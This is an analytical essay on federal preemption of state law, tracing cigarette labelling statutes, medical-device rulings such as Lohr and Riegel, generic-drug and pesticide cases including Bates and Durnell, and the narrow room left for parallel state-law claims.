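In 2009 Congress restored some of the state authority it had preempted in 1969, which it seldom does. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act kept the 1969 preemption clause in the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act but added an exception that lets states and localities restrict the "time, place, and manner, but not content" of cigarette advertising and promotion, even for health reasons.

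The exception would cover rules on where advertisements could appear, like those in Massachusetts. It did not revive the Massachusetts rules, because it applies only to state laws that took effect after the 2009 Act. New state rules would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. The exception also refers only to statutes and regulations, so *Cipollone* still appears to govern damages suits over advertising.

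Congress kept control of what the warnings say, but made them much stronger. It prescribed nine, including "Cigarettes cause cancer" and "Smoking can kill you", to fill the top half of the front and back of each pack. It also ordered the Department of Health and Human Services to add colour pictures of the harm smoking does. The department could revise the warnings by regulation if this would help the public understand the risks, so for the first time a federal agency could strengthen the label without a new law.

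The federal limit on content soon blocked a New York City rule. In 2009 the city's Board of Health ordered shops that sold cigarettes to display signs with graphic images, such as diseased lungs and decaying teeth. Philip Morris and others sued, and a federal judge struck down the order in 2010. A company spokesman welcomed the ruling that "only the federal government has the power to control the content of cigarette warnings", as CStore Decisions reported in *District Court Throws Out NYC Cigarette POS Warnings* (2010).

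A federal appeals court upheld that decision in July 2012. The city wanted shops to put up a separate sign with its own message, and had not tried to change the packs or the companies' advertisements. But the court held that the federal Act left it to the federal government to decide how to warn people about smoking, the Associated Press reported. The city had tried to put pictures in shops in the same year that Congress ordered similar ones for cigarette packs.

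### Whether stronger warnings would have come anyway

When Congress passed the 1965 Act, the FTC had already issued a rule requiring every cigarette pack and advertisement to mention death from cancer. Without the Act, that requirement would have applied, provided that the rule survived a challenge in court.

The FTC's power to issue rules requiring cigarette warnings was in dispute, and the 1965 Act expressly left the question open. The companies could have delayed the FTC's rule in court for years, and a court might have struck it down. The federal statute at least put the label on packs from January 1966.

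The FTC's later conduct suggests that the Act did delay stronger warnings, at least in advertisements. The agency had planned to require them from July 1965. It tried again when the ban on such rules was about to expire, and print advertisements began carrying a warning in 1972, once Congress no longer barred the FTC from requiring one. On packs, the 1969 wording remained until 1984, when Congress required four more explicit warnings, and the next overhaul came in 2009. Throughout this period, no state could require a stronger label, even as the evidence against smoking grew.

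It is harder to judge what the states would have done with that freedom. Several were considering rules in the mid-1960s, and the vote in California's senate shows that at least some state politicians were prepared to go much further than Congress. If one large state had required a tougher label, manufacturers might have put it on packs everywhere. They might also have persuaded Congress to step in, as they did in 1965. The industry's fear of conflicting labels was real and would have been a reasonable argument for one national label, but it does not explain why that label had to be weaker than the FTC's.

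Congress also did not need a permanent ban on state advertising rules to get a label onto packs. The 1965 compromise restricted advertising rules for only about four years, and it passed comfortably. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group that urged a veto if Congress barred the FTC permanently, called the Senate's temporary version "at least tolerable". Because the restriction would expire, regulators and states could prepare stronger measures, and Congress had to pass a new law to keep blocking them. When it did, it also strengthened the label and banned broadcast advertising. Once the restriction on the states became permanent, the industry no longer had to return to Congress to keep it.

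Losing failure-to-warn claims may have hurt smokers less than it first appears. Cipollone's jury heard such a claim for the years before 1966, when no federal law barred it, and her estate still received nothing because the jury thought she had known the risk. A warning on every pack probably made it easier for companies to argue that smokers knew the risk. The trial judge had predicted that a smoker would find it "extremely difficult" to prove the federal label inadequate, though he wanted smokers to have the chance to try. The surviving fraud and conspiracy claims were potentially more damaging to the companies, but they were also hard to prove, and Cipollone's jury rejected them.

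States also kept some powerful ways to reduce smoking. The Senate report on the 1969 Act said that the clause would "in no way affect" their power to tax cigarettes, regulate sales to minors or prohibit smoking in public buildings. These measures do not depend on persuading smokers with a label. A higher tax, for example, raises the price even for people who already know that cigarettes are dangerous.

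States could still tax cigarettes and ban smoking, and these measures could have caused much of any fall in smoking after 1965. Such a fall would therefore not show that the mild federal label was good enough. These remaining powers also show that preempting one kind of rule need not leave states helpless, as long as the clause is confined to that kind. But states could not use a tax to make a company disclose what it knew about its product. For that, they had to rely on fraud law, or on disclosure through channels other than advertising and labels.

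## Medical devices: federal approval as a bar to injury claims

Congress wrote the cigarette warning into the statute, so the same limit on state rules applied to every pack. For medical devices, it left the standards to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). How far state law applies to a device therefore depends on how closely the FDA has examined it.

### Why Congress acted in 1976

Companies had needed FDA approval for new drugs since 1938, but not for new medical devices, which Congress left largely to the states. By the early 1970s doctors were implanting pacemakers and artificial heart valves, and some of them failed. The most notorious failure was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive placed in the womb, which went on sale in 1970. About 2.2 million American women used it over the next four years. A House report linked it to 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages by mid-1975, and by early 1976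 its users had filed more than 500 lawsuits. These figures appear in the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the leading case on the federal law that followed.

California began requiring approval of new medical devices in 1970, and by 1976 there were 13 state statutes on the subject. Congress then passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which set up a federal system of regulation and displaced much of what the states had done. The preemption clause, in the U.S. Code's *State and local requirements respecting devices*, bars states from imposing any requirement related to a device's safety or effectiveness that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement applicable to that device.

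A state that wants to keep a stricter rule must ask the FDA to exempt it from preemption, whereas under HIPAA, the medical privacy law, a stricter state rule generally survives without permission. The agency's regulation, eCFR's *Exemptions from Federal Preemption of State and Local Medical Device Requirements*, requires the FDA to refuse if it decides that an exemption would not serve public health, taking into account the burden on interstate commerce. The House report gave California's law as an example of one the agency should exempt. Twenty years later the FDA had granted 22 exemptions, all for state rules on selling hearing aids.

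### Two routes to market

The Act sorts devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I and powered wheelchairs in Class II. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could cause serious injury, such as replacement heart valves.

A new Class III device is supposed to go through premarket approval. The manufacturer sends the FDA its safety studies, a full description of how the device works and is made, and the proposed label. The agency weighs the likely benefits against the risks and grants approval only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. After approval, the manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety.

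Most devices take a shorter route. Congress did not want to pull existing products off the market while the FDA reviewed them, so it let devices already on sale in 1976 remain on sale. To keep their makers from having a monopoly, it also allowed new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones. The FDA checks for equivalence in a process called 510(k) clearance, after the section of the original Act that describes it. According to the Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), which used figures from a 1987 congressional hearing, the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval and 20 hours on each 510(k) review. If the older device was dangerous, an equivalent new one may be dangerous too, and the FDA may never have assessed the safety of either.

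Congress expected the FDA to review the older devices fairly quickly, but the agency could not keep up, and the exception became the usual route to market. A 1983 House report found that nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 Class III devices introduced since 1976 had entered the market as equivalents of older ones. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices under 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32.

### Lora Lohr's pacemaker

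In October 1982 Medtronic told the FDA that it planned to sell a new pacemaker lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. By the end of November the agency had found the lead substantially equivalent to older ones. In its letter to the company, the agency warned that this finding was not official approval, and that implying otherwise to customers would count as misbranding.

Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with one of these leads in 1987. It failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She and her husband sued Medtronic under Florida law, claiming that the company had designed and made the device carelessly and had not warned of its known tendency to fail.

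Medtronic argued that the 1976 clause barred the whole suit. Against the design claim, it argued that the FDA's clearance was a specific federal requirement about the lead's design. All nine justices rejected that argument. The FDA had compared the lead with older products and let Medtronic sell it, but had not required a particular design. The Court adopted a lower court's description of the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety".

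The claims about manufacturing and warnings were harder, because federal rules did cover those subjects. Labels had to list hazards and side effects, and factories had to follow "good manufacturing practices". The manufacturing rules filled less than ten pages and included keeping staff "clean, healthy, and suitably attired". By five votes to four, the Court held that rules this general, which applied to almost every device, did not displace Lohr's claims. An FDA regulation supported the holding, because it limited preemption to cases where the agency had set "specific" requirements for a particular device. Justice O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters on this point, objected that the statute itself contained no such limit.

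A different majority of five concluded that tort duties could count as "requirements" under the clause. Justice Breyer, who supplied the deciding vote on both questions, imagined a federal rule that hearing aids must contain a two-inch wire. That rule would displace a state regulation requiring a one-inch wire, and he thought it should also displace a jury's verdict that using more than one inch was negligent. Justice Stevens and three others expected such conflicts to be "rare indeed".

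### Charles Riegel's catheter

The Court took up the conflict twelve years later, in a case about an approved device. In 1996, shortly after Charles Riegel had a heart attack, his doctor tried to widen one of his coronary arteries by inflating a Medtronic balloon catheter inside it. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval in 1994 and since approved two sets of changes to its label. The label advised against using the catheter in arteries as calcified as Riegel's and set a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel went on life support and had emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife Donna sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture. Riegel died before the Supreme Court ruled, and Donna continued the case.

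Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, considered two questions. The first was whether the federal government had set requirements for this particular catheter. He found that it had, because the FDA grants premarket approval to one device at a time, and the manufacturer must then make that device with almost no departures from the approved version. Premarket approval "*is* federal safety review", he wrote, whereas clearance exempts a device from that review.

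The second question was whether the Riegels' claims depended on state requirements that differed from the federal ones or added to them. Five justices had already said in *Lohr* that tort duties were requirements, and the Court had read similar words in the cigarette and pesticide statutes the same way. A jury that found the approved design or label defective would hold Medtronic to a different standard from the one the FDA had approved, so the Court rejected the claims by eight votes to one.

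The *Lohr* majority also allowed the claims because the duty to take care applies to every manufacturer, not specifically to makers of medical devices. Scalia rejected this argument in *Riegel* because nothing in the clause limits it to state duties that single out devices. The outcome then depended mainly on how specific the FDA had been.

Scalia also thought juries deserved less protection than state legislatures. He reasoned that a regulator can consider how many lives a riskier but more effective device would save. The FDA had authorised a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived. A jury sees the patient whom a device injured, while the patients it helped "are not represented in court". Justice Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, pointed out that a manufacturer facing a jury could still, in most states, offer the FDA's approval as evidence of due care.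 If a claim actually conflicted with the approval, the manufacturer could also argue implied preemption.

Medtronic had a good case for blaming the doctor, who had ignored two instructions on the label, and a jury might well have sided with the company. After *Riegel*, a manufacturer does not need such a defence, because the preemption clause blocks a suit over an approved design or label however strong the plaintiff's evidence is.

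States may still award damages when a manufacturer breaks a federal requirement. The lower courts had let the Riegels pursue claims that Medtronic had broken an express promise and had departed from federal standards in making the catheter, but both claims failed for reasons other than preemption. Ginsburg noted that the Court had not decided what happens when evidence of a defect emerges only after approval.

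### What Congress had in mind

Ginsburg thought the clause had a much narrower purpose, which was to keep state approval systems like California's from clashing with the new federal one. Congress knew about the Dalkon Shield suits when it wrote the Act, yet nobody in the hearings or debates suggested stopping them. She also pointed to drugs, which the FDA had been approving for nearly four decades by 1976 while patients went on suing their makers. Congress had put no preemption clause in those drug laws because no state was running a rival approval system. She found it odd to suppose that a law passed to protect patients from bad devices had taken away their right to compensation without giving them a federal one.

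The FDA had once held a similar view. In 1997 its chief counsel wrote that approval and tort liability provided separate layers of protection, because even a thorough review can miss problems that appear only with use. By the time of *Riegel* the agency had changed its position and supported Medtronic.

Scalia replied that Congress does not need a committee report to confirm what a statute already says. He argued that if Congress had wanted to treat devices like drugs, it could have given both the same clause or neither. He suggested that the text showed Congress was more concerned about patients who would go without new devices if 50 states' tort law applied to those devices than about patients injured by approved devices. Justice Stevens, who voted with the majority, rejected this explanation, calling it "a policy argument advanced by the Court, not by Congress." He found no evidence that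 anyone in 1976 thought lawsuits were holding back new devices.

Ginsburg was very probably right about the history, and Stevens agreed with her account. He voted against the Riegels because he thought the word "requirement" covered more than Congress had envisaged in 1976. Scalia argued that Congress is entitled to rely on the Court to read its usual terms consistently. That is reasonable for a Congress legislating today, but the 1976 Congress chose the word 16 years before the cigarette case established that it included tort duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* lists bills that members later introduced to overturn the decision, but none became law.

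The decision broke less with earlier rulings than the different outcome in *Lohr* suggests. 6abc's *Justices rule on medical device case* reported that seven federal appeals courts had already read the Act as barring suits like the Riegels', while the Eleventh Circuit in Atlanta and the Illinois Supreme Court had not.

### Why the lighter review displaced less state law

The same clause governed Lohr's pacemaker and Riegel's catheter, both high-risk Medtronic devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market. Medtronic lost the first case and won the second because the FDA had done much more with the catheter, including setting the details of its design and label. In *Lohr*, the Supreme Court contrasted general rules on labels and factories with a specific mandate that the government issues after weighing the competing interests on a particular point.

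This result depends on the clause's wording, which displaces state requirements that differ from or add to "any requirement applicable under this chapter to the device". The clause therefore displaces more state law as the FDA sets more requirements for a device, and none where the FDA has set none. The 1969 cigarette clause and the one in ERISA, the employee benefits law, each name a subject instead, so they can displace state law on that subject however little the federal government requires.

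The device clause is therefore the safer model for anyone worried that a weak national standard will displace stronger state ones. But how well it protects state rules depends on how specific the federal requirement is, not how strict it is. The 1965 cigarette label was mild but completely specific, since Congress dictated every word. If the FDA had spent only 20 hours on Lohr's pacemaker but had prescribed the exact dimensions of the lead, Medtronic would have had a much stronger argument against her design claim.

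The rule also came within one vote of going the other way. Under O'Connor's view, fewer than ten pages of general factory rules would have displaced state claims about careless manufacturing. A drafter who wants only specific federal requirements to preempt state law would be wise to put the word "specific" in the statute, which Congress did not do in 1976.

The argument for tying preemption to the depth of review is that patients who lose a right to sue get a thorough safety check in return, and manufacturers must submit to that check to earn protection. The check is not always so thorough. A company can sell a modified version of an approved device by applying for a supplement to the original approval. *Riegel* describes the FDA as judging supplements by largely the same criteria as new applications. But two defibrillator leads, Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis and St. Jude Medical's Riata, reached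 the market as supplements without the FDA requiring clinical data on them. Surgeons had implanted the leads in hundreds of thousands of patients before the companies recalled them.

### Generic drugs: losing a remedy without a preemption clause

The federal drug statute has no clause like the one for devices. Even so, two rulings based on implied preemption barred most injury claims against generic drug manufacturers.

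The first, *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), concerned metoclopramide (brand name Reglan), a drug for stomach and intestinal problems. Two patients who had taken the generic version said it had caused tardive dyskinesia, a neurological movement disorder (Arnold & Porter, 2011). State law required a manufacturer that knew or should have known of a danger to label the drug in a way that made it reasonably safe (Justia, *PLIVA, Inc., et al. v. Mensing*, 2011). Federal law required generic manufacturers to copy the brand-name label. The Court held by five votes to four that the manufacturers could not obey both laws, so federal law preempted the patients' claims.

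In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the injured patient argued that the drug's design was defective. A federal appeals court had allowed her claim, reasoning that the company could comply with both federal and state law by no longer selling the drug, according to FDA Law Blog's *Supreme Court Rules in Bartlett Generic Drug Preemption Case* (2013). The Supreme Court reversed, again by five to four. A company can always stop selling a drug, so accepting that argument would have left very little of this form of preemption. The ruling covers design claims that depend on whether the drug's warnings were adequate, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules generic drug design defect claims preempted by federal law* (2013).

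Bloomberg Law's *PLIVA Inc. v. Mensing* describes the Court's rulings on medical products as a "tradition of inconsistency". The table lists the four main rulings, including the 2009 one that allowed a suit against a brand-name manufacturer.

| Product | Preemption clause? | What the manufacturer can change by itself | Suit claiming the product needed a better warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device with 510(k) clearance | Yes | Much of the design and label, if the device remains equivalent | Allowed |
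| Device with premarket approval | Yes | Some safety improvements to the label and manufacturing | Barred, unless the maker broke a federal rule |
| Brand-name drug | No | The warning, to strengthen it | Allowed |
| Generic drug | No | Nothing on the label until the brand-name label changes | Barred |

The results are hard to defend as a policy for patients. Two people can take the same drug with the same label and suffer the same injury, and only the one whose pharmacist supplied the brand-name version can sue the manufacturer over the warning. Legally, the results are more consistent than they look. The manufacturer's freedom to give a better warning determined the outcome only where the statute had no preemption clause. The device statute has one, so although the maker of an approved device may strengthen some warnings without waiting for the FDA, a state may not require it to, because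 that would add to the federal requirement.

Generic drugs also show that even a light federal review can displace a good deal of state law if it ends in a rigid requirement. A generic manufacturer wins approval largely by showing that its product matches one the FDA has already approved, which resembles 510(k) clearance more than full premarket approval. But the FDA dictates the exact wording of the generic's label, whereas it never told Medtronic what form its pacemaker lead had to take.

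### What happened to safety and innovation

No study settles whether patients have suffered more injuries because of *Riegel*. The closest evidence is *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. It followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and matched large groups of injury suits in the federal courts with the companies' FDA applications for new products.

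Suits over devices with premarket approval fell after 2008, so the ruling seems to have kept claims out of court. Most federal appeals courts were already barring such suits before the ruling, so comparing the years before and after 2008 may understate the effect of preemption.

The study also partly supports Scalia's worry about new devices. While a company was defending a large group of suits, which took about seven years on average, it was around 40% less likely to apply to sell new products in the same category. Its competitors in that category slowed down too, but by less. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, it ended soon after the litigation did, and the companies kept filing patents at the same pace. Galasso and Luo conclude that the evidence from this industry does not support fears of a widespread chilling effect on innovation.

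Litigation also seems to have made later products safer. Devices that companies introduced during or after a wave of suits had fewer reports of deaths and injuries than those introduced before it, and more of the companies' patents dealt with safety problems. According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute (2024), companies facing suits appear to put more resources into safety-related technology. If so, *Riegel* probably brought some new devices to market sooner and weakened one of the pressures to make them safer. The study does not show which effect was larger. Its safety measure also depends on manufacturers and hospitals, which may report problems unevenly.

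Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studies what happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements for some established types of device but not others. Companies produced more and better new technology, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Severe adverse events did not increase, and they declined where manufacturers faced greater liability. Rogers reads this as a sign that standards and liability after a product goes on sale can partly replace review beforehand. Under *Lohr* and *Riegel*, a manufacturer also becomes easier to sue when its device moves from premarket approval to 510(k) clearance, so liability tends to increase as review gets lighter. His results give no reason to expect the same safety record if a government reduced review and liability at once.

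Galasso and Luo also found that the likelihood of litigation depended significantly on whether incident reports were public. Companies and hospitals must report serious incidents to the FDA, which normally publishes the reports in a searchable database. Between 1999 and 2019, however, the agency collected reports on about 100 categories of device in a separate, nonpublic system. Disclosure is therefore valuable partly because it lets injured people find out what went wrong and seek compensation. *Riegel* left the reporting duties in place, but for approved devices it barred most of the lawsuits in which patients could have used the reports.

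## State remedies for breaking federal standards

After *Riegel*, a patient could no longer argue that the design the FDA had approved was defective, but could still sue a manufacturer that had departed from it. Lawyers call this a parallel claim because the state-law duty matches a federal one. State law adds only a remedy, usually damages, that the federal statute does not provide. Under a federal ceiling, a parallel claim is often the only claim an injured person has left, and it covers only conduct that violates the federal standard.

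### Why a remedy is not a requirement

The idea comes from *Lohr*, the 1996 pacemaker case. The device statute bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and justices on both sides of the case agreed that a suit to enforce a federal rule imposes no such requirement. Justice O'Connor wrote that the threat of damages gives a manufacturer another reason to comply but does not change what it has to do. State law may also require the plaintiff to prove something extra, such as carelessness. The majority thought this made the state duty narrower than the federal one, and that it would be strange to displace a state rule for that reason.

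The U.S. Supreme Court (2005) applied the same reasoning to pesticides in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences*. In the 2000 growing season, 29 Texas peanut farmers used Strongarm, a new Dow weedkiller that damaged their crops and failed to control the weeds. Its label recommended it "in all areas where peanuts are grown", but the farmers said Dow knew, or should have known, that it stunted peanuts in alkaline soil like theirs. Before the next season, Dow obtained approval for a new label in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico that warned against using Strongarm on such soil.

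A federal appeals court had rejected the farmers' claims because a verdict against Dow would induce it to change its label. The Supreme Court called this test overbroad. "A requirement is a rule of law that must be obeyed," it wrote, and a verdict that merely gives a company a reason to act is not a requirement. Judges must therefore look at the legal duty behind each claim. A preemption clause about labels does not block claims that a company failed to design a product safely, test it carefully or honour a warranty, because those duties do not govern what a label says.

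The claims for fraud and failure to warn did concern the label. They could survive only if Texas law imposed the same requirements as federal law, which prohibits "misbranding", meaning the sale of a pesticide whose label is false or misleading or lacks adequate warnings. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to compare the two. Smokers could not save a claim by showing that state and federal law matched, because the 1969 cigarette clause barred every state requirement on its subject, including one identical to a federal rule.

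Dow and the federal government objected that juries in 50 states would each give the misbranding ban a different meaning. The majority replied that people had sued over pesticide warnings since before the 1947 federal statute, and that nobody had shown any real hardship to manufacturers or the EPA. They also thought such suits could uncover dangers the agency did not know about. Justices Thomas and Scalia disagreed with parts of the opinion but accepted its central point, that states may add remedies for breaking the federal standard.

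### How a court tests for equivalence

A court asks whether a company could break the state rule while obeying the federal one. If it could, federal law displaces the state rule to the extent that the two differ. The table includes several examples the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *Bates*, along with the point about carelessness from *Lohr*.

| State rule | Federal rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The label must say "poison" in red letters | The same | The state rule survives |
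| The label must say "DANGER" | A regulation assigns "CAUTION" to products of that toxicity | Federal law displaces the state rule |
| A company pays damages for a false label if it was careless | No false labels, careless or not | The state rule survives because it is narrower |
| Fraud law covers more statements than the federal ban does | No "false or misleading" statements | Federal law displaces the excess |

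The state and federal rules do not have to use the same words, and the state rule does not have to mention the federal one. At trial, the manufacturer can ask the judge to explain the federal rule to the jury, including any regulations that fill in its details. The jury should then find the manufacturer liable only if it also broke the federal rule.

This test works well when the federal rule is specific, because anyone can check whether a word appears in red. It is much harder to apply when both laws require "adequate" warnings, because a jury and a federal agency may disagree about what is adequate, and the test does not determine whose judgment prevails.

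### Claims that belong to the federal agency

The U.S. Supreme Court limited state remedies in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). The FDA had twice refused to clear the manufacturer AcroMed's bone screws and plates for spinal surgery. With help from a consulting company, Buckman, AcroMed then split the device into its components and got clearance to sell them for use in the long bones of the arms and legs. Surgeons put the screws in patients' spines, and about 2,300 lawsuits followed. Many of the patients claimed that the companies had lied to the FDA about the intended use, and that the screws would otherwise never have reached the market.

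All nine justices agreed that these claims failed. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for seven of them, reasoned that a company's dealings with a federal agency exist because of federal law, so states have no traditional role in policing them. The FDA can investigate a suspected fraud and then decide whether to seek a fine, seize the product or prosecute. He thought state juries would interfere with those choices. He also thought companies might send the agency masses of documents it did not want, for fear that a jury would later find their disclosures incomplete, or stop seeking clearance for devices that doctors could use for other purposes.

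Rehnquist also relied on a provision that reserves enforcement of the federal drug and device statute to the federal government. He cautioned that *Lohr* did not allow a state claim for every violation of that statute. Lohr had accused Medtronic of carelessness, which state law prohibited long before the FDA regulated devices, but the claim in *Buckman* depended entirely on the FDA's application process.

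The ruling is easier to defend as protection for the agency than as protection for patients. The FDA can punish only the fraud it discovers, and its fines do not compensate anyone. Lawsuits give patients a reason to look for fraud and a legal way to obtain company documents.

*Riegel* and *Buckman* together leave "a narrow gap" for state-law claims, in the words of a federal appeals court quoted by the defence lawyer and blogger Bexis (2010). The manufacturer must have broken a federal rule, because otherwise the state duty would add to federal law. The claim must also rest on a duty that state law imposes independently, because otherwise it would amount to private enforcement of the federal statute.

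Suppose the FDA approved an implant with a battery sealed by a particular weld, and the battery leaked. If the manufacturer had used a cheaper weld, the patient could sue for careless manufacture, since the approval required the particular weld and state law requires care. If the manufacturer had used the approved weld, *Riegel* would block a claim that it should have chosen a stronger one. If the manufacturer had won approval by faking its test results, *Buckman* would block a claim based on the deception.

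### How specific the federal duty must be

The phrase "a narrow gap" comes from litigation over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis defibrillator leads. Medtronic withdrew the leads in October 2007 after studies showed they were fracturing and giving patients unnecessary shocks. The fractures had led to at least five deaths, according to MPR News' *Judge dismisses suits against Medtronic* (2009). A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed about 1,200 consolidated cases in January 2009, and the Eighth Circuit upheld his decision in *Bryant v. Medtronic* (2010). *Medtech Product Liability in 2010* (2011), from Faegre Drinker, a law firm that defends manufacturers, reports that federal preemption and stricter pleading rules ended more than 8,000 Sprint Fidelis claims.

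The *Bryant* patients argued that Medtronic had broken the FDA's general rules on good manufacturing practice. The Eighth Circuit wanted them to identify a requirement in the FDA's approval of the lead. They replied that they couldn't, because the approval file was confidential. The court accepted that this might excuse a patient whose own lead was badly made from identifying one. But these patients said that every lead was defective, which the court regarded as an attack on the FDA's decision to approve the device. The court also held that *Buckman* barred their claim that Medtronic had been slow to report injuries to the FDA.

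Two months later the Seventh Circuit took a view more favorable to patients in *Bausch v. Stryker*. Margaret Bausch had received an artificial hip that failed. Days before surgeons implanted it, the FDA had told the manufacturer that its production methods did not meet federal standards. The manufacturer argued that the general manufacturing rules were too vague for a jury to enforce. The court disagreed, because the rules bound every manufacturer and the FDA enforced them. It also thought it unfair to expect a patient to cite confidential documents before a court had ordered the company to produce them.

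The Seventh Circuit had the better argument, at least where the FDA has already found a violation. A rule definite enough for the agency to enforce against a factory should be definite enough to support a patient's claim. The manufacturers' position is also odd in light of *Lohr*, where the vagueness of the same manufacturing rules helped the patient because rules that general did not displace state law. Once a device is approved, the approval displaces any stricter state duty, so the patient has to rely on a federal rule, and the manufacturer can then use that rule's vagueness against the claim.

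The plaintiff in *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), Richard Stengel, became paralysed after complications from a pump that delivered pain medicine to his spine. He claimed that Medtronic had learned of the danger after the FDA approved the pump and had not reported it to the agency. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed, reasoning that Arizona's duty to warn patients could include a duty to warn someone likely to pass the information on, in this case the FDA. Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a post on a blog for defence lawyers, points to a difficulty that one of the judges raised at the time, which is that Stengel would have to prove that the reports would have reached his doctors and changed his treatment.

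The Eighth and Ninth Circuits thus treated much the same failure differently, because the Ninth Circuit found a state duty that matched the federal one. In 2018 the Arizona Supreme Court rejected the Ninth Circuit's reading of Arizona law in *Conklin v. Medtronic*, holding that state law does not require a manufacturer to report to the FDA. A claim like Stengel's would now fail there. In other states, the claim depends on how their courts define the duty to warn. A legislature that wants to keep such claims could write the duty into a state statute, although a court might still see a duty to report to a federal agency as purely federal.

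### What *Monsanto v. Durnell* did to *Bates*

*Bates* did not settle whose judgement of an "adequate" warning counts, and the question arose again in the litigation over Roundup. In California, Edwin Hardeman won $25 million after a jury found that Monsanto should have warned him of a cancer risk. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to review it a year later, as Capital Press reported in *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling*. The Eleventh Circuit also allowed such claims, but in 2024 the Third Circuit held that federal law preempted them, according to the law firm Dechert.

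Durnell's case settled the disagreement. Missouri's appeals court had compared state law with the federal misbranding ban, as *Bates* appeared to require, and upheld his $1.25 million verdict because both required adequate warnings. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2026, as Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*.

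The two sides disagreed mainly about which federal requirement to compare with Missouri's. Durnell chose the misbranding ban, and Monsanto the EPA-approved label, which had no cancer warning. The majority sided with Monsanto. The preemption clause protects requirements imposed "under" the pesticide statute, and the majority read this to include the agency's decisions as well as the statute's text. A manufacturer must use the approved label and can face penalties for changing it without permission. A state duty to add a warning therefore went beyond the federal requirement. The majority also considered *Riegel* "dispositive", since the device clause has almost the same wording and FDA approval of a device had the same effect.

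Durnell's best argument relied on another part of the statute, which provides that registering a pesticide is not a defence to an offence under the act. A company can therefore be guilty of misbranding even if the EPA approved its label, which suggests that approval does not determine what the law requires. The majority replied that this provision covers only enforcement by the EPA, and that applying it to tort suits would punish manufacturers for doing what the agency had told them to. Justice Jackson accepted Durnell's argument in her dissent. She also asked why the Court in *Bates* would have told the lower court to compare Texas law with the misbranding ban if the EPA's approval of Strongarm's label had been enough to decide the question.

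The majority distinguished *Bates* because it concerned a pesticide's effectiveness rather than its safety. The EPA had stopped checking most claims about effectiveness in 1979, so it approved Strongarm's label without judging whether the product suited alkaline soil. In contrast, the agency had repeatedly studied whether glyphosate causes cancer. This difference explains the two outcomes well. *Bates* had also said that an EPA regulation calling for "CAUTION" would defeat a claim that the label should have said "DANGER". *Durnell* extends that principle from regulations covering whole classes of product to the EPA's decision about a single label.

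The decision is harder to reconcile with the spirit of *Bates*. In that 2005 case, the Court described lawsuits as a way to draw new dangers to the EPA's attention and relied on the presumption against preemption. The *Durnell* majority left new evidence to the EPA's own procedures and did not mention the presumption, an omission that Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Roundup Decision* (2026) notes with approval.

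*Bates* still allows some state suits. A manufacturer that leaves off a warning the EPA required has broken both federal and state law, and *Durnell* does not prevent a state from awarding damages for it. The majority stressed that Durnell had not accused Monsanto of departing from the approved label. Farmers can also still sue over false claims about effectiveness that the EPA never reviewed. *Durnell* seems unlikely to block suits over a pesticide's design, though Reed Smith expects it to because *Riegel* barred design claims against device manufacturers. The device clause covers any requirement related to safety or effectiveness, while the pesticide clause covers only labelling and packaging.

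Reed Smith also argues that *Durnell* undermines *Bausch* and *Stengel*, because the justices rejected Durnell's comparison as too general. The argument has some force against any claim that would effectively require a new label, but it is weaker against *Bausch*. The EPA had made a specific decision about Roundup's label that contradicted the verdict, whereas the FDA had found that the factory that made Bausch's hip was breaking the general rules. *Durnell* held that a specific federal decision prevails over a general federal standard, not that courts should ignore the general standard when there is no specific decision.

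The federal government's position has changed with almost every case. It supported claims like the farmers' in 2000, opposed them in *Bates*, and told the Supreme Court in 2022 that states could require cancer warnings. By 2026 it was supporting Monsanto, according to KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026). States that rely on parallel claims cannot expect steady federal support.

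### Enforcement by state officials

A state can also enforce federal standards through its own statutes. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Bates* that a state may make breaking a federal labelling rule a state offence and impose its own penalties. This can make a difference when the federal agency is short of staff or federal fines are small.

California's food and drug law adopts the federal labelling rules as state rules, including one that requires labels to disclose artificial colouring. In the *Farm Raised Salmon Cases* (2008), shoppers sued several grocery chains for not disclosing that their farmed salmon, which would otherwise be greyish, had been coloured through its feed. The chains argued that only the federal government could enforce the federal food statute. The California Supreme Court ruled that the shoppers were enforcing a California statute, and that Congress had expressly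 allowed states to adopt labelling requirements identical to the federal ones. *Buckman* did not apply, because nobody had accused the chains of deceiving the FDA.

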